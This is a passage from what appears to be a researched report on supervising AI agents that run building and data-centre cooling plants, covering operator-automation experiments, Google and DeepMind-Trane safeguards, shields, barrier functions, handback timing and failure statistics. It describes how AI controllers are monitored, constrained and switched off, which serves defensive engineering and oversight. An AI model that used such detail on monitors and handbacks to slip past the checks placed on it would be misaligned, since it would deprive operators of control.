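These scores measure how consistent the effects were, not how large they were, so a site could not use −0.34 to estimate how many extra minutes an operator would need. Takeovers got worse with more automation in only five of the nine experiments.

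The trade-off between routine work and takeovers looked sharpest in six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that selects an action. The score was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for takeovers, but the results for the individual experiments indicate that only two of the six measured takeovers, and the same researchers ran both. If the boundary between analysing information and selecting an action is real, it lies at a lower level of autonomy than many buyers would expect. Google's 2016 cooling system had already crossed that boundary, even though it only gave advice. The −0.90 is a reason to test operators who receive recommendations, but it is too little evidence for a general design rule.

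Jamieson and Skraaning object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In those four, airline pilots did better at routine work with more automation, Air Force personnel did worse, and the other two experiments found no effect. Their objection is a fair criticism of applying the meta-analysis to control rooms. But only one of the four, with air-traffic controllers, measured performance after the automation failed, so the four are also weak evidence against the trade-off.

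Jamieson and Skraaning have also run studies in realistic simulators of nuclear power stations. In the best known, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), licensed crews worked through realistic procedures with different amounts of computer support, from none to high. Their awareness of the situation increased with automation, the opposite of the predicted effect. Automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well crews handled failures.

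Their other studies support the same conclusion, though less firmly. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes an experiment at the French utility EDF in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient without harming performance after a failure. But the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone, and did not have to use the procedures.

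A 2009 study tested automation that was closer to an autonomous agent. It took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when it failed. Screening flagged 17 of 144 cases as probable out-of-the-loop events. After experts examined those cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. But the study varied displays, staffing and scenario difficulty, not the degree of automation, so it could not compare performance with that under less automation.

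Much of the disagreement may come from differences in what failed. Wickens and colleagues point out that in the 2020 experiment a valve in the plant failed to close, while the computerised procedures kept working correctly. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself. A computer that helps crews manage faults would probably help them deal with a stuck valve.

Wickens and colleagues raise other doubts:

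- The test of awareness asked crews which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. Someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, which is half of the trade-off.
- With eight crews per condition, it may have been too small to detect a difference.
- The crews' own ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulty did get worse with more automation.

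Jamieson and Skraaning had already answered some of these points. Their laboratory had found expected effects in other experiments with similar methods, and scores on the awareness test did change with the scenario. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether the effect carries over to complex workplaces.

Both sets of results could be right, because they may apply to different failures. The nuclear experiments suggest that automation need not hurt the operator's response when a pump breaks while the agent is working properly. The student experiments are the more relevant warning when the agent itself stops or sends bad setpoints. Licensed nuclear crews also have long training, written procedures and colleagues to consult, which could explain part of the difference. A lone night operator in an office building resembles neither a nuclear crew nor a student in a laboratory,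 so a site should rehearse both kinds of failure with its own staff.

### Experiments with AI advice

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested several operator aids in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25, and the analysis covered 87 of them. One group worked with an ordinary alarm system. A second also had alarm prioritisation, which filters out less critical alarms, and a third had on-screen procedures as well. The fourth had all of this plus an AI adviser, which detected faults early, described their likely consequences and listed recovery steps.

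Each participant faced three faults. Two affected a storage tank and set off few alarms. The third was a cooling failure that threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. The participant had to keep the plant running for 18 minutes until a field operator could repair the cooling fault. The table shows what each aid added to the ones before it.

| Aid added | Two faults with few alarms | Reactor fault with an alarm flood |
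|---|---|---|
| Alarm prioritisation | Little change | Participants kept control for longer and made fewer errors |
| On-screen procedures | Faster response in one fault, steadier performance in the other | Little change |
| AI adviser | Faster reactions and recovery, fewer alarms | No clear improvement |

The adviser therefore helped most with the easier faults. It did not significantly reduce the rate of outright failures in any of the three. During the flood, when an operator would most want help, simply filtering the alarms helped more than the adviser did.

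Amazu and colleagues made almost 100 statistical comparisons, so about five would look significant by chance. The adviser's effect on speed is strong enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the same is probably true of the extra time gained from prioritisation. The evidence that prioritisation reduced errors is weaker.

In a related experiment, the advice came partly from a reinforcement-learning agent. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared about 47 people, with and without an adviser that recommended exact control values, in the same kind of simulated plant. Those with the adviser reacted faster and reported a lower workload, but they recovered the plant only about as well as the others and scored lower on overall performance. Eye tracking showed that they concentrated on the AI's suggestion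 instead of the written procedure. The abstract reports that situation awareness improved with the adviser, but the detailed comparison reports that it was lower.

This study suggests that speed and workload alone are not enough to judge an adviser. It is not independent of the larger experiment, because the two share a simulator and several researchers. Abbas and colleagues also treated the agent's suggestions as optimal, so participants who departed from them tended to do worse, and the design cannot show whether people would notice a bad suggestion.

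In an identification task reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public abandoned their own first answer for incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Plant operators may accept bad proposals more often than this, because the participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while an operator who receives a proposed setpoint has often not worked out an alternative.

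The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. This complicates the advice to ask operators why they refuse a proposal, because requiring a typed explanation for refusal but only one click for approval encourages approval. A short menu of reasons, with an equally quick question before approval, would make the two choices closer in effort.

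People can also reject good advice. In an experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants who had reason to worry about how others would see them followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.2%. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, but the answers they substituted were right only about 25% of the time. An operator who fears looking like a button-presser might similarly reject sound proposals to show judgement. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

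*Trustworthy AI* (2025), a field study of air-traffic controllers in the United Kingdom, found that they kept adjusting their trust in response to local conditions and shared experience. An operator could similarly learn from experience how a frozen agent behaves, but an agent that retrains every night may stop behaving in a way the operator has just come to rely on.

### Remedies

**Fewer but better alarms** have the most direct support, from the alarm flood in Amazu and colleagues' experiment. They also address the half-hour limit on attention, since alarms can keep monitoring for longer than people can. Bainbridge warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people, and recommended software that analyses alarms as well as displaying them. Operators will not reliably notice that an alarm system has failed after months without trouble, so a site also needs scheduled alarm tests.

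Filtering alarms does harm if it hides one that the operator needs. In the reactor fault, participants with prioritised alarms kept control for longer, but their control settings were further from the values in the procedure. A site should therefore keep the filtered alarms in a log that operators can open, and check after each incident whether the filter hid any useful alarms.

**Regular manual operation** is meant to prevent the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impractical. There is good evidence that experienced operators control a process more smoothly, but it does not show how much practice is needed to prevent the decline. A site would have to find out by testing its staff at intervals.

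In a building, practice in taking over has to include choosing setpoints or restarting equipment by hand, because if the operator only switches off the agent, the rule-based controller takes over and the operator is still just watching. One hour of practice in every eight-hour shift would take up an eighth of the agent's running time. If the agent normally saves 9–13% of the plant's energy, as Luo and colleagues measured, and the operator does no better than the old rules, the average saving would fall by about 1.1–1.6 percentage points.

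Practice on a simulator uses less energy than practice on the real plant and can include dangerous faults. A very simple simulator can teach how a plant generally behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore advised teaching general problem-solving strategies, and thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

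**Showing operators several options** may keep them better informed, because they have to choose. The meta-analysis gives this idea some indirect support, since the problems seemed to grow once automation selected the action. The GridOptions user test included no poor plans, so it cannot confirm the benefits that Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues also propose interfaces that ask operators to contribute to a decision, or that show them patterns in their own past choices. For example, a chiller-plant screen could ask for the operator's preferred setpoint before showing the agent's. The operator would then have their own answer to defend, as the cadets did. This extra step would be too slow for routine changes but could suit a few important decisions a day.

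The evidence that explanations help people supervise automation is mixed. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, participants who found the AI easier to understand had better situation awareness, but the correlation does not show which caused which, since people who understood the plant better may simply have found the explanations clearer. Wickens describes an experiment in which making an imperfect automated air-traffic adviser more transparent had benefits. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that better displays of the automation's state made takeovers easier, but it had too few experiments to rule this out.

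An explanation helps most when the operator can check it against other information. For example, an operator can compare "Stopping chiller 1 because the load will fall by 20% in the next hour" with the weather and the building's schedule. A list of the sensor readings that most influenced a neural network gives the operator much less to test.

**Planted errors** can keep people alert by giving them more to detect, but Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. In one experiment Bainbridge cites, operators performed worse with a computer's help. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

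A safer version places a few bad proposals in the approval queue and uses software to block them from being carried out, even if the operator approves them. Operators should know that they will be tested, but not when. The tests would measure how often operators catch bad proposals, and the case for requiring their approval depends on that rate. If an operator caught 14 of 20 planted proposals, the estimated rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46–88%. Running 20 tests at one a week would take almost five months, and the result would apply only to errors like the planted ones.

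It is less certain that such tests make people better at catching real errors. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis trained participants by exposing them to automation failures beforehand, so they cannot establish whether this helps. A simulator is a better place to study this than the running plant, because operators can experience many failures there in a day without learning to distrust the agent that runs their plant.

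## Limits on an agent that acts without approval

People are poor at spotting a rare bad command, so a plant whose agent acts without approval needs safeguards that work without human supervision. Engineers can restrict the commands an agent may send, check each command before it reaches the equipment, and return control to the old control rules when something goes wrong. Google's data centres and the DeepMind and Trane chiller plant used all three safeguards.

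### Google's recommendations, 2016

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system trained on records from thousands of sensors. One group of neural networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by that of its computing equipment. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could avoid recommending settings that would break an operating limit.

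In a live test, the system cut cooling energy by 40%. Evans and Gao equate this with a 15% cut in "PUE overhead", the part of PUE above 1. In a building with a PUE of 1.10, the overhead would fall from 0.10 to 0.085. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports a 15% improvement in overall PUE, which would give the same building a PUE of 0.935. This is impossible because a building's total energy use includes the energy its computers use.

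There is little published evidence for the 40% figure. Evans and Gao show only one graph of a typical day of testing. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Lazic and colleagues criticised the claim in 2018 for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Jim Gao, who led the work and now runs a company that sells similar controllers, says the pilot covered a couple of data centres. He and the operators at a site in Iowa thought the first recommendations were wrong, but tried them anyway and saw energy use drop. If they had trusted their own judgement, they would have rejected good advice. The operators also grew tired of checking their email every 15 minutes and entering the new settings by hand.

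### Direct control, 2018

Google then let the system send its own commands. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that it read the sensors every five minutes, predicted the results of many combinations of settings, and sent the best permitted one from the cloud to the data centre. They list eight safeguards. The last column of the table is an analysis of what each safeguard needs to work, and does not come from Google.

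| Safeguard | When it acts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation: the agent drops actions it has little confidence in | Before a command | Low confidence whenever the prediction is wrong |
| Two-layer verification: the cloud software and then the local control system check each action | Before a command | Correct limits and accurate sensors |
| Constant communication between the cloud and the plant | All the time | A safe response when the connection fails |
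| Continuous monitoring for broken constraints | All the time | Sensors that reveal trouble early enough |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | After a violation | A neutral state that suits the current conditions |
| Smooth transfer, to prevent sudden changes | During handback | Time to make the change gradually |
| Rules and heuristics as a backup | After handback | Rules that staff have kept up to date |
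| Human override, which supersedes any AI action | At any time | A person who notices the problem |

Only the first two can stop a bad command before it takes effect. The local check is especially useful because it runs at the site, under limits the operators control, and would still work if the cloud software sent erroneous commands. But if both layers rely on the same faulty temperature sensor, both will let the same bad command through.

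Google also confined the agent to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. Gamble and Gao planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Each widening would give the agent more authority, although it would still be graded fully autonomous, so a site should review the limits each time it widens the range.

Energy use per ton of cooling was initially 12% lower than before AI control, and around 30% lower nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the increased savings to additional data, and their graph shows training examples growing from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Other causes are possible because the graph plots a trailing twelve-month figure, which the weather and the particular months included could have affected, and because Google compared the agent with past performance instead of alternating it with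 the ordinary controls.

The drop from 40% in 2016 to 30% in 2018 does not measure the effect of the narrower range, because the first figure is for cooling energy in a test at one data centre and the second is an average across several data centres on a different measure. Gamble and Gao explain how the safeguards work but give no counts of violations, failovers or overrides, so it is unclear how often the plant needed them.

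### Is Google's system reinforcement learning?

Neither of Google's two announcements uses the term "reinforcement learning". Both describe a search for the best setting, using networks that predict the results of each option. This could equally be predictive control, in which a controller plans ahead with a model of the plant. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) does not count Google's cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although the same section refers to "earlier reinforcement learning" in Google's data centres.

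Gao calls the system reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind and Google, provide better evidence by describing the core of their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one Google used in 2018. It is therefore largely settled that the 2018 system used reinforcement learning. This is less clear for the 2016 system, which learned from historical records and left the actions to people. Some of the confusion may come from a separate Google project. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* reports that this project cut costs by 17.9% using predictive control.

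The two approaches overlap so much here that an operator learns little from the name. It is more useful to know whether the agent experiments on the working plant and how often its model changes.

It is unclear whether the 2018 controller still runs. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, its current page on data-centre sustainability, reports an average PUE of 1.09 for 2025 but does not mention AI-controlled cooling. Data Centre Magazine described the system in the present tense in January 2026, but it also dates the rollout across Google's global fleet from 2016, when, according to Gao, only a pilot existed. Data Phoenix calls DeepMind Energy, the team Gao led, "now-defunct", but Google could have kept the software after the team closed.

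The 2016 result is still the industry's best-known benchmark, according to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026). The institute warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may poorly predict savings at other sites.

### How the DeepMind and Trane agent chose a command

Luo and colleagues published their algorithm in much more detail. Every five minutes, the agent had about one minute to choose a command:

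1. Hand-written rules set the number of chillers to run.
2. The agent generated candidate actions by varying the other settings around their present values, mostly in small steps with a few large ones. It dropped a combination as soon as it broke one of the 59 action constraints, and kept a random sample if more than about 100,000 remained.
3. Ten neural networks predicted what each candidate would do over the next 15 minutes. They estimated the plant's average power and the highest or lowest value of each reading covered by the 24 observation constraints.
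4. The agent removed every candidate whose predicted reading, plus a margin for uncertainty, broke a limit.
5. In 95% of decisions, it chose the candidate with the lowest predicted power after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In the other 5%, it chose at random, favouring candidates that looked promising but uncertain.
6. The building management system ran its own safety checks on the command.

The action constraints did much of the work. Seven of the action's twelve parts were continuous settings such as temperatures. Trying only four values for each of these, along with every possible number of chillers, towers and pumps, gives

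4⁷ × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 ≈ 7 million combinations

The action constraints typically left the agent with about 100,000 actions to consider. Ten networks had to assess each one, so the agent still needed about a million assessments every five minutes.

The ten networks had the same design and training data, but each started from different random weights and received the data in a different order. The predictions of such networks tend to differ more in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones. The agent used the standard deviation of the ten predictions, σ, as its measure of uncertainty.

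In step 5, the agent penalised uncertain candidates in normal operation but favoured them during experiments. Suppose the predicted power is 300 ± 5 kW for candidate X and 296 ± 12 kW for candidate Y. Normally the agent adds the uncertainty, compares 305 with 308, and chooses X. When experimenting, it subtracts the uncertainty, compares 295 with 284, and is more likely to choose Y. The agent chose experiments from the same filtered list as ordinary decisions, so it never deliberately tested an action that it expected to break a limit.

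### The uncertainty filter

For an upper limit, a candidate passes step 4 if

predicted reading + α × σ ≤ limit

Luo and colleagues set the safety factor α to 1. Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F.

| Candidate | Predicted highest temperature | Uncertainty, σ | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.6 °F | 0.3 °F | 44.9 °F | Passes |
| B | 44.5 °F | 0.8 °F | 45.3 °F | Removed |

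Candidate B has the lower predicted temperature, but the agent removes it because its prediction is less certain. If the real errors were normally distributed with standard deviation σ, A would still break the limit about 9% of the time, and B about 27%. Raising α to 2 would remove A as well, since 44.6 + 0.6 is 45.2, which is over the limit. A larger α makes violations less likely but leaves the agent fewer ways to save energy. The facilities tolerated small violations of the observation constraints, so the engineers did not need to prevent every one.

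The real risk may be higher than these percentages, because σ measures only how much the networks disagree. If none of the ten had learned how the chiller's setpoint affects the temperature, they might all predict 44.6 ± 0.1 °F whether the setpoint was 42 °F or 52 °F, and both candidates would pass. An action constraint that capped the setpoint would then be the only protection against the 52 °F command.

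### The switch and the return to the old rules

The rule-based controller ran the plant by default. The agent could send recommendations, but they had no effect until an operator turned on AI control in the building management system.

Control returned to the rules automatically if the agent broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount, or if it failed to produce an action because of a software fault or conflicting constraints. DeepMind's team and Trane could each also disable the agent whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable.

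After a manual stop, someone at Trane had to turn the switch back on. Luo and colleagues do not state clearly whether this also applied after an automatic handback. A site should decide in advance whether a person must restart the agent after an automatic handback, because an agent that resumes as soon as the reading recovers may repeat the same mistake several times an hour.

### Two three-month trials

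Luo and colleagues tested the agent at two sites for about three months each. One was a plant that cooled several university buildings, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. They alternated daily between the agent and the rules, so both ran in similar weather. Because a week has an odd number of days, each also ran on every day of the week.

The engineers discarded the first two hours after each change of control, when the plant might still be responding to the previous controller. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group. This method is much fairer than Google's, which compared the agent with an earlier period.

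Trane had tuned the rules beforehand, so the agent's savings of about 9% and 13% might have been larger at an ordinary plant. The agent gained most in cool weather and at low load. In hot weather the machines ran close to full capacity, so the agent had less to decide.

The savings also grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that the agent learned from more data, that software fixes helped, or that autumn weather left more room for improvement. They could not separate these explanations, which is another reason to be cautious about the rising savings in Google's data centres.

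The agent kept to the observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the old rule-based controller. Both controllers broke some limits that turned out to be too tight. The agent's violation count therefore means little without the old controller's count for comparison.

Discarding two hours after each handover makes the energy comparison fairer but removes the data needed to tell whether handovers went smoothly. Three months of alternating days contain about 90 handovers. A site that copies the design should analyse the discarded hours separately.

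Rawat regards the trials as two live field experiments, not as evidence of a broad and lasting rollout. Such evidence is generally scarce. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployed cooling agents has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms.

### What went wrong

Some constraints contradicted each other. In an invented example, one constraint might require at least 1,500 gallons per minute through each running chiller while another caps the total at 2,800, so no flow satisfies both when two chillers are running. In the real plant, filtering sometimes left the agent with no candidate actions, and the engineers had to trace the conflict and decide with Trane which constraints to relax. They found other overly strict limits by comparing the agent with the rule-based controller, which had sometimes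 taken useful actions that the agent was not allowed to take.

These problems arose partly because nobody had written the limits down before. Facility managers could recognise a violation when they saw one, but found it hard to list every possible violation in advance. Some limits were also complicated. One had the form

t ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) × (o − l₂))))

where t is a measured temperature and the other symbols are a mixture of measurements and values chosen by the manager. Suppose that o is the outdoor temperature, and that l₁ = 50, h₁ = 44, l₂ = 60, h₂ = 90 and h₃ = 52, all in °F. The limit is then 52 °F on a 60 °F day, 50 °F on a 75 °F day and 47 °F on a 90 °F day. If the outdoor sensor read 5 °F too low on the 75 °F day, the limit would rise by 1 °F, and the log would show full compliance with the wrong limit.

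Some sensors drifted out of calibration, stuck at one value or stopped reporting. The software could fill a short gap with a recent reading, but the engineers found some faults only by watching the agent closely or after the plant had taken control away from it. Some sensors used different units from the constants in the constraints, a mistake that can disable a safety check. Water at 10 °C (50 °F) breaks a 45 °F limit, but a program that compares 10 with 45 will approve it.

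The model's failure to account for the agent's actions was a more fundamental fault, because steps 3 to 5 all depend on the model's predictions. The engineers came to judge new models mainly by whether their predictions changed sensibly when one action changed, and they accepted a higher average error to get this.

During the trials, engineers also made several changes to the software on Trane's side that turned the agent's actions into equipment commands. After any such change, a site should test the limits again, even if the agent is the same. The trials were too short to compare versions of the agent with and without each remedy, so they do not show which safeguards mattered most.

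### Why a command can be guaranteed and a reading cannot

If the agent proposes a setpoint of 47 °F and the upper limit is 46 °F, the software can refuse the command or send 46 °F instead. The agent cannot exceed the limit, however poor it is, as long as every command passes through this check and the check works.

No such check exists for a future reading, as a simple model of the water temperature shows:

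next temperature = T + 0.5 × (s − T) + d

Here T is the current temperature, s is the setpoint and d is the warming from everything outside the controller's influence. Suppose the water is at 44 °F and the limit is 45 °F. If a chiller fails and d is 3.5 °F, even the coldest permitted setpoint of 40 °F gives 44 − 2 + 3.5 = 45.5 °F, so no permitted setpoint can keep the water within the limit. An engineer can guarantee that the temperature stays within the limit only for a stated range of d, and only if the model is accurate.

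*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction for electricity grids. Restricting the agent's commands is straightforward, but finding commands that keep voltages and line loads within their limits is difficult because a grid responds in complicated, nonlinear ways.

A command that is guaranteed to stay within its limits can still be unsafe. Every setpoint can stay within its permitted range while the building overheats, and the hotel's limit on each valve movement still allows a series of small movements to close the valve. Fixed command limits must also suit the worst conditions expected at the site, which makes them stricter than necessary on most days.

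### Penalties and safety layers

Many research agents have no separate check. Their designers subtract a penalty from the reward when a reading breaks a limit, or adjust the size of the penalty during training until violations become rare enough (a method called Lagrangian relaxation). Su and colleagues classify both methods as encouraging compliance without guaranteeing it.

A limit can also be weaker if it applies to a total or an average over time, as it does for some agents, instead of to every step. Suppose a chiller-plant agent must keep the water's average excess over 45 °F to 0.1 °F across the 288 five-minute steps of a day. That allows 28.8 degree-steps, so the water could be 5 °F too warm for 25 minutes and still meet the requirement. This may be acceptable for comfort in an office, but not for cooling servers that would overheat in ten minutes.

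A safety layer is a stronger limit than a term in the reward because it corrects a command after the agent has chosen it. *District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve* (Yu, Hui and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety layer for a network that sends chilled water to many buildings. The network is committed to cutting its electricity use when the grid needs support. The agent changes the flow of water, which indirectly changes the chillers' power, and the safety layer adjusts any flow command that would violate the commitment. Comfort is part of the reward, so the agent can give up a little of it.

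This division is sensible because failing to deliver what was promised could destabilise the grid, while a slightly warm room would not. However, Yu and colleagues tested the design only in simulation. A safety layer also needs an estimate of how flow affects power, and its corrections depend on the accuracy of that estimate.

### Shields, barrier functions and backup controllers

A shield is a program that blocks or replaces any action that could lead to an unsafe state, according to its own model of the plant. Suppose three chillers can each supply 400 tons of cooling, and the agent tries to stop one. The load is 700 tons, which two chillers could meet, but it might reach 850 tons within the two hours before the stopped chiller is allowed to restart. The shield blocks the action because two chillers can supply only 800 tons.

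A shield must allow only actions that leave the plant in a state from which it can remain safe. Checking that the next reading will be acceptable is not enough, because the water might stay cold for ten minutes after the stop and then warm up with no remedy available. The shield's guarantee holds if the model includes everything that could happen, including a load of 850 tons.

A control barrier function limits how fast the plant may approach a boundary. For the 45 °F limit, let h = 45 − T, the remaining margin. The controller must choose a command for which

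next h ≥ (1 − k) × h

where k is between 0 and 1. With k at 0.25, the water may use up at most a quarter of its remaining margin in one step. At 43 °F it may warm to 43.5 °F, but at 44 °F only to 44.25 °F.

A filter then sends the permitted command closest to the agent's proposal. In the simple temperature model, with the water at 44 °F and no disturbance, a proposed setpoint of 46 °F would bring the water to 45 °F in one step. The filter lowers the setpoint to 44.5 °F, which brings the water to 44.25 °F. If it must allow for up to 0.2 °F of unexpected warming, it lowers the setpoint to 44.1 °F. The correction is small when the proposed command is close to a permitted one, so a barrier function can interfere less than a shield that rejects the command. But the barrier function needs a good model of how the plant responds, and this simple version would miss a chiller shutdown whose effect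 appears an hour later.

Su and colleagues list "barrier function" methods among those that only encourage safe behaviour. They may mean a different technique with a similar name, in which a training penalty grows as the agent approaches a limit. A buyer should ask whether a supplier's barrier function filters live commands or was only used to train the agent.

A verified backup controller takes over when the agent brings the plant too close to danger. "Verified" means engineers have shown that the backup can keep the plant safe starting from any state in a defined region. A monitor must switch to the backup before the plant leaves that region, so the agent can be as complex as its designers want.

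The timing can be calculated in advance. Suppose the water could warm by 0.15 °F a minute, the monitor checks every five minutes, and the backup needs ten minutes to stop the rise. The monitor must then hand control back by

45 − 0.15 × (5 + 10) = 42.75 °F

If an automatic handback waited until the water was half a degree over its 45 °F limit, the temperature could rise another 2.25 °F, to 47.75 °F. The handback in the DeepMind and Trane plant responded only after a violation had begun, so it could shorten violations but not prevent them. The old rules that served as the backup were familiar but unverified, and they sometimes broke the same limits as the agent.

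| Technique | What it guarantees | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command limits | Commands stay within range | Every command passes through the check | Permitted commands combine badly |
| Filter with ten networks | Nothing strictly; it makes violations less likely | The networks disagree when they are wrong | All ten share the same error |
| Shield | The plant stays in states from which it can remain safe | The model includes everything that could happen | An event outside the model |
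| Control barrier function | The reading stays within its limit | An accurate model and a bound on disturbances | A delayed effect or a larger disturbance |
| Verified backup | The plant stays safe after the switch | The monitor switches in time and the backup equipment works | A late switch or a failed chiller |

Su and colleagues say that shields and safety layers guarantee hard constraints in theory, but caution that the guarantee may not hold in a real power system, because simulations differ from the actual grid and renewable output and demand are uncertain. They also find that agents rarely learn on real equipment, and that those that do are mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management. For most chiller plants, strict command limits and a well-tested handback are a more realistic starting point than a mathematical proof about the whole building.

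### Designing the handback

Handing control back gradually can take too long in an emergency. Suppose the agent has set the chilled water to 47 °F and the old rules call for 42 °F. Changing the setpoint by 1 °F every five minutes protects the equipment from a sudden jump but takes 25 minutes. That is fine if an operator is ending a routine trial, but too slow if the servers are already overheating. The site therefore needs both a gradual procedure and a fast one, and the software needs a way to select the right one.

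Yu and colleagues found that after a district cooling network has reduced its power, it may cool every building back to its normal temperature at once, creating a new peak in demand just as the grid has stabilised. Their agent learned to spread the recovery over time. A rule-based controller that takes over from an agent may not do this, so engineers should test the handback with a warm building as well as under normal conditions.

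If a cloud-based agent loses its connection to the site, the equipment may keep following its last setpoint while the weather changes. A timer can return the equipment to rule-based control after, say, two missed updates. The timer should run on local hardware, because a program in the cloud cannot send a handback command over a failed connection.

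## Judging whether monitoring alone is enough

At a site with fixed limits and a tested handback, someone still has to decide when operators can stop approving the agent's actions and only monitor them. Four tests provide most of the evidence. The two quickest come first because they can rule out an agent before a months-long trial.

1. **Response time.** After an alarm, control must return and the equipment must recover before the process reaches harm. In the server-room example below, the site has ten minutes.
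2. **Injected faults.** Engineers cause faults on purpose and check that the safeguards respond. If the safeguards catch 59 out of 59, they probably miss fewer than 5% of such faults.
3. **Running without failure.** Ninety clean days still allow a failure rate of up to 3.3% a day. Showing fewer than one failure a year takes about 1,100 days.
4. **Performance.** Measuring a 10% energy saving, even roughly, takes about four weeks of agent control. A 5% saving takes about four months.

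The site should apply the tests to each type of action separately. An agent could pass the tests for half-degree setpoint changes and still need approval to stop a chiller.

### Response time

Monitoring protects a plant only if

detection time + decision time + handback time < time until harm

The relevant time runs from when a reading crosses the alarm threshold to when the equipment has recovered, which can be several minutes after someone intervenes.

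Suppose a server room is at 24 °C and the agent makes a mistake that lets the room warm by 0.5 °C a minute. The servers are at risk above 32 °C, which the room would reach in 16 minutes. An alarm set at 27 °C would sound after six minutes, leaving ten to respond. The step times in the table are illustrative.

| | Operator hands back control | Software hands back control |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the sensor reports and the alarm sounds | 1 minute | 1 minute |
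| Decision: someone reaches the screen and works out what is wrong | 6 minutes | None |
| Handback: the old rules take over and cooling recovers | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Total | 11 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Temperature when the warming stops | 32.5 °C | 29.5 °C |

The operator is one minute too slow, so the handback has to be automatic. The operator can still watch the room and deal with the cause afterwards.

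An earlier alarm would also give the operator more time. If the operator needs 11 minutes, the alarm must sound at 26.5 °C or below (32 − 0.5 × 11). But an alarm set close to the room's normal temperature will sound more often for harmless reasons, and operators who hear many false alarms tend to respond more slowly.

The assessor should use the fastest plausible rate of warming in the room, not the average. If a heavy computing load raised the rate to 0.8 °C a minute, the time after the alarm would shrink from ten minutes to just over six. The automatic handback would still have about a minute to spare. The handback would fail if the monitoring software read the sensor every five minutes instead of every minute, because detection alone could then take five minutes.

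Su and colleagues list such delays among the main obstacles to using learned controllers on real power systems. Sensors, communication links and computation each add delay, so a command can arrive too late to have its intended effect. One remedy is for the agent to forecast the system's state when its command will arrive. Another is to compute commands in advance and store them next to the equipment. In buildings, computation is rarely the problem. The hotel agent that Ali and colleagues describe returns decisions in less than a fifth of a second, while a person may need minutes to reach a screen.

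Operators' response times vary, so a site should measure them in unannounced drills, including some at night. Even if operators respond in time in all of 20 drills, the true rate of late responses could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

An automatic handback to the old rules helps if the agent caused the warming, but not if a chiller has failed and those rules cannot cool the room either. The site then needs another response, such as starting a standby chiller or shutting down some of the servers.

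### Rare failures

An agent that has run for three months without a failure may seem safe, but the statistics are weak. If the chance of a failure on any day is p, the chance of 90 clean days in a row is (1 − p)⁹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/90) ≈ 3.3%

If the true failure rate were above 3.3% a day, a run of 90 days without a failure would occur less than one time in 20. After such a run, the site can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3.3% a day, but that still allows about 12 failures a year. In general, n days without a failure limit the daily rate to about 3/n with the same confidence.

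| Days without a failure | Highest daily rate still plausible | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 8.2% | 30 |
| 90 | 3.3% | 12 |
| 365 | 0.8% | 3 |
| 1,100 | 0.27% | 1 |

If one failure occurs during the trial, showing a rate below one failure a year would take longer, about 1,730 days in total.

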